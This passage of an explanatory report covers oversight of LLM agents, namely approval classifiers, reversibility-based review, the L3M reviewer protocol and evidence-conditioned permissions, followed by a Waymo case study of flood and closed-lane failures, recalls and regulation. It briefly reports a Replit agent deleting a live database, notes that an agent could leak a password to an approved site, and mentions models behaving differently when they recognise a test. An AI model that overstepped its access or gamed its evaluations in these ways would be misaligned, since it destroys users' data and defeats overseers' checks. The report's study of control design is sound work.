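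*Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem* (Wang, Li and Tian, 2026) takes the opposite view, that human participation is indispensable. A request such as "fix this bug" leaves out much of what the user wants, and no classifier can recover information that nobody supplied. An attacker who can mislead the agent may also be able to mislead a second model that checks it. The disagreement narrows when deciding whether a command is dangerous is separated from deciding whether the work is what the user wanted. A classifier can make the first decision more reliably than a tired person can, but only the user can make the second. Anthropic's own data fit this division, since users approve 97% of individual requests but reject 39% of the plans that Claude presents to them.

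### Approval based on reversibility

If agents cannot predict their own failures well, one option is to base who approves an action on its possible consequences. Reversibility affects the cost of a mistake. If asking costs $5 and a mistaken edit takes $20 of work to undo, the cost rule lets the agent act with up to a 25% chance of error. If nobody can undo the mistake and it costs $5,000, as in the earlier delivery example, the limit is 0.1%, and few agents could be shown to meet it. Requiring approval only for irreversible actions roughly approximates this calculation without needing a confidence estimate.

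Auto mode, which is in everyday use, works partly in this way. Its classifier is meant to block actions that are irreversible, destructive or directed outside the user's environment. After a block, the agent looks for a safer method or asks the user. If the classifier blocks three actions in a row, or twenty in a session, the system goes back to manual approval.

Whether an action is reversible can depend on context. For example, resetting a folder of code to its last saved version destroys work only if the folder has unsaved changes. The classifier therefore receives the state of the folder before it classifies such a command.

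A classifier can misjudge an action, and Eisenach, George and colleagues (2026), in *L3M*, describe a stricter design in which fixed rules decide what needs review. L3M is a system from Amazon for running agents, and its developers have proved some of its checks mathematically. An agent may act without review if the system can undo the action or if a person has limited its reach in advance. For example, it can edit files freely because the system saves the old contents first, and it can fetch web pages only from sites that a person has listed. Running an arbitrary command meets neither condition, so it goes to review:

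1. A second model judges the command safe or unsafe, and may suggest a safer way to do the same work.
2. The agent keeps the command, switches to the safer way, or gives up.
3. If the agent keeps a command that the reviewer judged unsafe, it defends its choice and the reviewer judges again.
4. If they still disagree, a person decides.

The team tested how these restrictions affected performance on 37 command-line tasks. Claude Opus 5 made up to three attempts at each, and the table shows the share of tasks it solved at least once. In the reviewed run, the system automatically approved any command on which the two models still disagreed.

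| System | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Claude Code with all permission checks off | 59.5% |
| L3M, any command allowed without review | 41.7% |
| L3M, commands reviewed | 40.5% |
| L3M, only undoable or limited actions | 27.0% |

Without taking any action that required review, the agent could therefore do about two thirds of the work it managed in L3M with free use of commands. Much of the gap between L3M and Claude Code may be unrelated to safety, because the team had not tuned L3M for performance. Review made no clear difference to success but used about 85% more model calls. The agent and the reviewer failed to agree on 2.4% of the commands. Since commands made up a quarter of all actions, a person would have had to decide on about 6 actions in 1,000, few enough for that person to read each one properly.

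These tests measured how much work the agent completed but did not measure how much harm the rules prevented. Eisenach and colleagues also stress that an action with limited reach can still do damage. If an agent can read a password and publish files to an approved site, it can publish the password there, and deleting the file afterwards does not make the password secret again. Undoing an action requires someone to notice the mistake while the saved copy still exists. If an agent makes small errors in a hospital's stock records for a month, staff may be unable to tell which entries to restore, even though each edit was reversible when it was made.

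### Permissions that follow the evidence

Permissions tend to widen over time. Wang and colleagues surveyed 21 agent products as of April 2026 and found that 16 let users set boundaries, such as which folders an agent may open, and 15 asked for approval during a task. Each click on "always allow" widens the boundary, and they found no product with a principled way to narrow it again. In July 2025, an agent made by Replit deleted a live database during a development task because its settings gave it more access than it needed. By June 2026, half of the active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written rules that approve some commands automatically, and that share was growing by about one percentage point a week.

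Auto mode reverses some of this by ignoring any user rule broad enough to let the agent run arbitrary code. But it does this regardless of how well the agent has been working.

In *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents*, Shajari (2026) proposes permissions that shrink and recover as the evidence for them changes. A person first sets a ceiling on the agent's permissions. Engineers then record the evidence behind each permission and the conditions under which that evidence applies. When a condition stops holding, the evidence no longer counts, and the system recalculates what the agent may do. New evidence can restore a permission, but only up to the ceiling.

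Suppose a hospital lets an agent place orders of up to $10,000 because it made no serious mistakes in 1,000 test orders from the current suppliers. If a supplier changes how it lists prices, those tests no longer apply to orders from that supplier. Although the agent hasn't changed, it can then only recommend those orders until staff have tested it on the new lists. Competence-aware systems also adjust how much an agent can do on its own, but they learn from people's approvals, which may reflect trust more than evidence.

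If an agent queues an order just before its limit falls, the order could still be carried out under the old limit. In Shajari's design, every change of permissions creates a new version number, and each approved action carries the number that was current when it was approved. The component that carries out actions rejects any with an old number, so the order must be approved again.

Shajari tested the design only on scripted scenarios with a simulated stockbroker. The tests confirmed that the design reduced permissions, restored them and blocked outdated actions as intended, but they did not measure whether this prevents harm in real use. The design also depends on engineers listing the right conditions. If nobody recorded that the test orders assumed a certain price format, a change in that format would go unnoticed and the agent would keep its $10,000 limit. New tests at regular intervals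 could reveal some of these gaps, but their results are misleading if a model behaves differently when it recognises a test.

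## What have driverless taxis shown about limits found in service?

Waymo, Alphabet's driverless-taxi company, has tested its limits on public roads, driving 61.5 million miles since 2023 according to a California State Assembly paper. In 2026 the company twice had to withdraw cars from conditions it had allowed them to enter: flooded roads and closed freeway lanes.

When Waymo finds a safety defect, it has to file a recall with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal vehicle-safety regulator, even if the repair is only a software update. These filings record what went wrong, what the company did about it, and when.

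### Flooded roads

On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo car reached a flooded road with a 40 mph speed limit near San Antonio, Texas. According to Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), the car detected water that might be impassable, slowed down and kept going. The fault was in the software's response, since on faster roads it could slow for floodwater without stopping.

Waymo left the cause of the defect blank in its filing, but stopping distances may explain why faster roads were harder. A car that takes half a second to react and brakes at 4 m/s² on a wet surface would need about 49 metres to stop from 40 mph, and 21 metres from 25 mph. On the faster road, it would have to detect that the water is too deep when it is more than twice as far away. Stopping in a traffic lane is also dangerous, as described earlier, so designers have a reason to prefer slowing down to stopping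 when it is unclear whether the water is too deep.

On 20 April, Waymo took less than a day to narrow the limit by excluding more times and places with a raised risk of flooding on faster roads. It did this with weather-related controls and changes to the cars' maps. The restriction covered all 3,791 cars that could drive without a person. Four days later, Waymo's Safety Board decided on a recall. In a letter of 11 May, *ADS Software May Allow Vehicle to Drive onto a Flooded Roadway* (2026), NHTSA treated the restriction as an interim remedy and required an amended report describing the final one.

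The restriction worked for a month. On 20 May, floodwater stranded a Waymo car in Atlanta before officials had issued any flood alert, and the company paused service in more cities.

The interim remedy changed where the cars went without changing how they responded to water. A limit of this kind protects a car only if the warning arrives early enough for the car to leave before the road floods. Suppose heavy rain floods an underpass at 4:20 pm, an alert follows at 4:35, and the cars need ten minutes to clear the area. The flooded underpass is then open to them for 25 minutes. If one car reaches it every six minutes, about four will arrive in that time.

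Official alerts are also meant to warn whole districts, and a storm can flood one low underpass without justifying a warning. Waymo could withdraw its cars whenever heavy rain is likely, but it would then suspend service on many days when no road floods. Waymo faces the usual tradeoff between missed alarms and false alarms, but if it relies on official alerts, forecasters set the threshold.

The cars' own sensors could shorten the exposure. If the first car to reach the underpass stopped at the water and reported it, Waymo could close that road to the rest of the fleet, so only one car would face the flood instead of four. But this plan depends on the first car stopping, and the car near San Antonio did not stop.

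To show that the limit was safe to widen, Waymo would need trials on a closed road in which cars approach water of different depths at full speed, by day and by night. Dry weeks would not have shown this, nor would storms during which the cars stayed away. To keep relying on alerts, the company would also need records of how often roads flooded before the alert came.

### Closed freeway lanes

The freeway case began with a larger operational design domain (ODD), which California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) approved on 21 November 2025, according to Waymo's *Advice Letter 0004* to a state commission. Engadget's *Waymos are starting to run on freeways again* reports that Waymo started opening freeway rides to the public that month. *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (Aguilar Prieto, 2026) lists five areas that eventually had these rides: the San Francisco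 Bay Area, Los Angeles County, Phoenix, Miami and Austin.

Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) describes 13 entries into freeway construction zones in April and May. In Phoenix, cars failed to recognise ramp closure signs and drove past them into planned roadworks. In the Bay Area, seven cars drove between the cones marking a closed lane. Waymo attributed the Bay Area entries to software that gave too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards, failed to recognise the construction zone, or both.

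The table's dates up to June come from that filing. The dates for the autumn incidents come from *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026), which draws on the November recall documents.

| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 11 April | A car enters a freeway construction zone in Phoenix |
| 19 April | Five more entries in Phoenix |
| 20 April | Waymo's Field Safety Committee begins its review, which leads to restrictions on freeway driving |
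| 18 May | Seven cars enter closed lanes in the Bay Area |
| 19 May | The committee meets and restricts freeway driving again |
| 8 June | Waymo's Safety Board decides on a recall |
| 16 June | Waymo begins updating the software |
| 25 June | Freeway driving begins to resume |
| 29 June | The last cars capable of driverless operation receive the update |
| 1 October to 6 November | Eight closed-lane incidents |
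| 9 November | Three more |
| 11 November | The California DMV's freeway ban takes effect |
| 17 November | News of a national freeway pause |
| 19 November | Waymo files two more recalls |

Press reports differ on the size of the June recall. Waymo's filing gives 3,871 cars, all with its fifth-generation driving system and able to use freeways without a driver. Rivers puts the November recall at 4,488 cars, which appears to be the whole driverless fleet.

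The June update was meant to help Waymo's cars recognise freeway construction zones better, prioritise them over other hazards and slow down when they might already be inside one. Waymo also changed how it identifies planned roadworks and gave its remote staff more ability to help a car that had entered a closed zone, which provides a backup if the update fails. The company then returned its cars to freeways in stages, starting in Phoenix.

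### The November ban

In early November, three cars entered an active construction zone on a closed section of US Route 101 near Burlingame, south of San Francisco. The sources give different dates. Potter, in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*, gives 5 November, but Rivers lists a group of three incidents on 9 November. KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’*, published on 17 November, reports that the cars entered the zone the previous week, which fits 9 November better.

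About a day later, a Waymo car tried to pass police vehicles that were deliberately slowing traffic on Interstate 280. An officer swerved in front of it to slow it down, and footage of the encounter spread widely.

The DMV barred Waymo from the state's freeways on 11 November, calling its driverless operation there "an imminent hazard to public safety". A DMV spokesman told KQED that the new incidents came after the restrictions and corrections that followed the May entries. The order applied only to California, but Waymo also stopped freeway rides in its other markets. The company said the California incidents had involved no collisions or injuries and that it was evaluating its performance, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Halts Freeway Rides After Crackdown by California DMV* (2026).

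One of the recalls filed on 19 November covers cars entering closed freeway lanes, which Waymo says happens in unusual circumstances. At the end of November, Waymo was still working on a permanent fix. Until it has one, the remedy is to keep the cars off freeways, much as its interim remedy for flooding was to keep them away from places likely to flood.

### Who noticed, and how quickly

In April and May the cars drove into the construction zones without identifying the limit, and the company's committee recognised the pattern afterwards. The committee began its review nine days after the first Phoenix entry, by which time there had been five more. In May it met the next day, but seven cars had already made the same mistake. Every car in a fleet runs much the same software, so if one car mishandles a closure, others are likely to as well.

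Elliot Slade, a passenger in one of the Bay Area cars, may have had some warning. He told The Washington Times (2026) that the car "started freaking out" as the lanes merged. If its behaviour changed before it passed the cones, a runtime monitor might have used that change as a signal to slow down or call for remote help. One passenger's impression is weak evidence of such a change, but the car's recordings could show whether it happened.

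In November, the DMV barred the company's driverless taxis from freeways. The order came two or six days after the Route 101 entry, depending on which date is right, and up to six weeks after the first of the autumn incidents. Two earlier rounds of restrictions had given the company good reason to watch closely for entries, but it left the freeways open to its taxis until the regulator intervened.

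### Did the corrections hold?

The April measures improved the cars' awareness of freeway closures, but they did not prevent the Bay Area entries a few weeks later, when cars drove between cones rather than past a sign. The June update addressed both kinds of entry, but cars entered closed lanes again in the autumn. Correcting one failure can leave a similar one uncorrected. The engineers who refined TaxiNet's monitor also found this when skid marks caused failures after they had dealt with those caused by shadows.

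It is harder to say whether the June update helped at all. There were 13 entries in the 38 days from 11 April to 18 May, and 11 in the 40 days from 1 October to 9 November. The counts are similar, but the restrictions in April reduced freeway driving, and the fleet may have driven far more freeway miles in the autumn. Judging the update would require knowing how many closed lanes the cars passed correctly in each period. The rate of entry fell by more than 90% if they passed 1,000 in the spring and 10,000 in the autumn, but barely changed if they passed 1,000 each time.

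Even if no car had entered a closed lane in the 98 days between the return to freeways and 1 October, that would have proved little. Littlewood and Strigini's formula would still give only a 71% chance of another 40 days without an entry.

Waymo has had similar trouble with school buses, which drivers must not pass while their red lights are flashing. It updated its software in late 2025 after its cars failed to stop for such buses. Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) reports that NHTSA has opened an inquiry into whether the update failed, and that most of the violations happened after Waymo said it had deployed the update. The inquiry covers nearly 3,000 cars.

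The second recall of 19 November looks more promising, though it is too recent to judge. It followed a collision in which a car obeyed a police officer's directions at an intersection, and then something briefly blocked its view of the officer. Waymo completed the software update on 6 November, almost two weeks before it filed the recall. The company could reproduce this specific sequence of events in simulation. "Closed lane" covers a much wider range of situations, since cones, signs, barriers and police cars can be arranged in many ways.

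### What would justify reopening the freeways

Potter reports that the DMV wants proof that Waymo's cars can reliably detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other road hazards. Testing this requires a numerical standard for "reliably". The department has set no timetable.

If the DMV accepted cars entering no more than 1 in 1,000 closures, the rule of three would require them to pass about 3,000 closures without entering any. These should be separate closures, because a hundred cars passing the same row of cones on one night amount to little more than one trial. The sample should include both the arrangements that caused trouble before and new ones that nobody used while writing the fix.

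Waymo could collect much of this evidence without endangering road workers. Potter notes that the company is still testing on freeways with trained specialists behind the wheel. A specialist can brake before a car crosses the cones, and engineers can record what the software was about to do. Waymo can also set up closures on a private track and vary the cone spacing, lighting and traffic. However, according to Claims Journal, the California ban covers testing as well as operation. If that includes cars with a specialist at the wheel, Waymo will have to collect the road evidence in other states, where signs and layouts may differ.

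Returning to one city at a time, as Waymo did in June, would not be enough to answer the question. Good results in Phoenix would be stronger evidence about the closure signs that cars had missed there than about rows of cones in the Bay Area.

### A good average and a failing context

Waymo defends itself by pointing to its overall record. Potter cites its claim that, over the miles its cars have driven without a person at the wheel, they had 95% fewer serious crashes and 82% fewer crashes causing injury than human drivers. The company called the November episodes "largely isolated incidents".

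Both percentages come from Waymo and depend on the benchmark used for human drivers. A fair comparison has to match the cities, road types and hours of driving, and allow for minor crashes that human drivers never report. An outside assessor would therefore need Waymo's mileage by road type as well as its crash reports. Still, the choice of benchmark alone is unlikely to explain reductions this large, and accepting them is consistent with supporting the freeway ban.

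Suppose one mile in 100,000 runs beside a closed lane, and a Waymo car is 1,000 times as likely to injure someone on such a mile as a human driver is on an average mile. Those miles would add 1% of the human injury rate to the car's overall rate. If the car's rate elsewhere were 82% below the human rate, its overall rate would still be 81% below. Only about 615 of 61.5 million miles would be beside closed lanes, too few to measure the injury rate there with any precision.

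The closed-lane entries are even less visible in Waymo's crash figures, because none of the 11 autumn incidents caused a collision. But 11 entries without a collision are weak evidence that such entries are harmless. The 95% upper bound on the chance of a collision is 24% per entry, and it is higher if incidents on the same day share a cause.

Banning Waymo's cars from freeways could cause more injuries than it prevents if they are much safer than human drivers on freeways as a whole, because some passengers would ride with human drivers instead. Testing this requires injury rates for Waymo and human drivers on the same freeways, rather than averages dominated by city streets. The two risks also fall on different people, since passengers choose to ride in the car, while a road crew relies on the closed lane to keep traffic away.

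### Rules on recognising the edge of the domain

Before deployment in California, a manufacturer must certify under the DMV's *Article 3.8. Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* that its vehicles are designed to be incapable of driving themselves outside their disclosed operational design domain (ODD). It must identify common conditions in which they cannot operate reliably, such as fog, wet roads or construction zones, or explain how they leave autonomous mode safely. It must also describe how the system reacts outside its ODD, for example by moving out of the traffic lanes, stopping, or passing control to a remote driver.

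A company can enforce a geographic boundary with a map because the car tracks its location, but a boundary made of cones or water works only if the car recognises it. The rules require manufacturers to keep maps up to date as roads change and to consider reliable public information. That should help with planned roadworks like those in Phoenix, but not with a lane that a police officer closed five minutes ago.

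For such cases, the regulations that California adopted in April 2026 let local emergency officials send an electronic order to clear an area. According to California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026), companies must direct their cars to leave within two minutes. This is faster than waiting for a weather alert, but someone must still notice the danger and send the order before a car arrives.

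To change its approved operating limits, a manufacturer of ordinary cars must submit an updated safety case and complete 25,000 test miles throughout the intended operational design domain (ODD). Completing those miles without a failure is evidence only that the failure rate is below about 1 in 8,300 miles. If closed lanes appear on one mile in 100,000, there is a 78% chance that the test would include none, unless the company sought them out. The mileage test can reveal that a car is generally unready, but evidence about rare contexts has to come from the safety case.

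UN Regulation 157 covers automated lane keeping in cars that still have a driver. The system must recognise every situation in which it has to ask the driver to take back control. If the driver does not respond, the car must carry out a manoeuvre that minimises risk, normally by slowing to a stop, but it may not begin this until at least ten seconds after the request. A driverless taxi has no driver to take over, so it has to find its own safe response, perhaps with remote help.

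### Rules on reporting

The UN regulation requires manufacturers to monitor their systems in service and report critical incidents to the authority that approved them. California's new rules are more specific about data, requiring companies to report system failures, immobilised vehicles, hard braking and miles driven, and they expand the reporting of collisions. The DMV can then restrict a company's fleet size, locations, speed or operation in certain weather without withdrawing its whole permit. The November order was a restriction of this kind.

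An entry into a closed lane may not appear in any of these measures if the car doesn't brake hard, break down or hit anything. California also requires a recorder that keeps at least 30 seconds of sensor data from before a collision, but it doesn't have to keep the data when a car drives through roadworks without touching anything. Police may now send the manufacturer a notice when an officer sees one of its cars commit a moving violation.

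A more useful report would include every entry into a closed or flooded road, whether or not anyone was hurt, and an estimate of how many such roads the cars had avoided. The regulator could then calculate how often the cars failed to avoid these roads in each context, and compare the rates before and after an update. Companies would have to identify closures that their cars had failed to recognise, for instance by checking routes against road agencies' records of planned work. Those records would have covered the Phoenix ramps, but companies would still need reports from officers or the public to identify temporary police closures.
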